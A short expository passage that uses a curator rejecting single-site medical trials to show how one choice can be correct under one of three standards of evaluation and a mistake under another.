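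A choice can be correct under one of the three standards and a mistake under another. Suppose the curator rejects single-site trials because she believes they exaggerate the benefits of treatment, and she stands by this after seeing every conflict. Her rejections are correct under the first standard. They would be mistakes under the second if good evidence showed that single-site trials in her field were as reliable as larger ones, and she would have accepted them had she known this. Now suppose her belief is right, but the list is meant to help doctors treat a rare disease that only one hospital has studied. Rejecting the only available trials would defeat the purpose of the list, so the rejections would be mistakes under the third standard, even though she had every fact right and meant each one.
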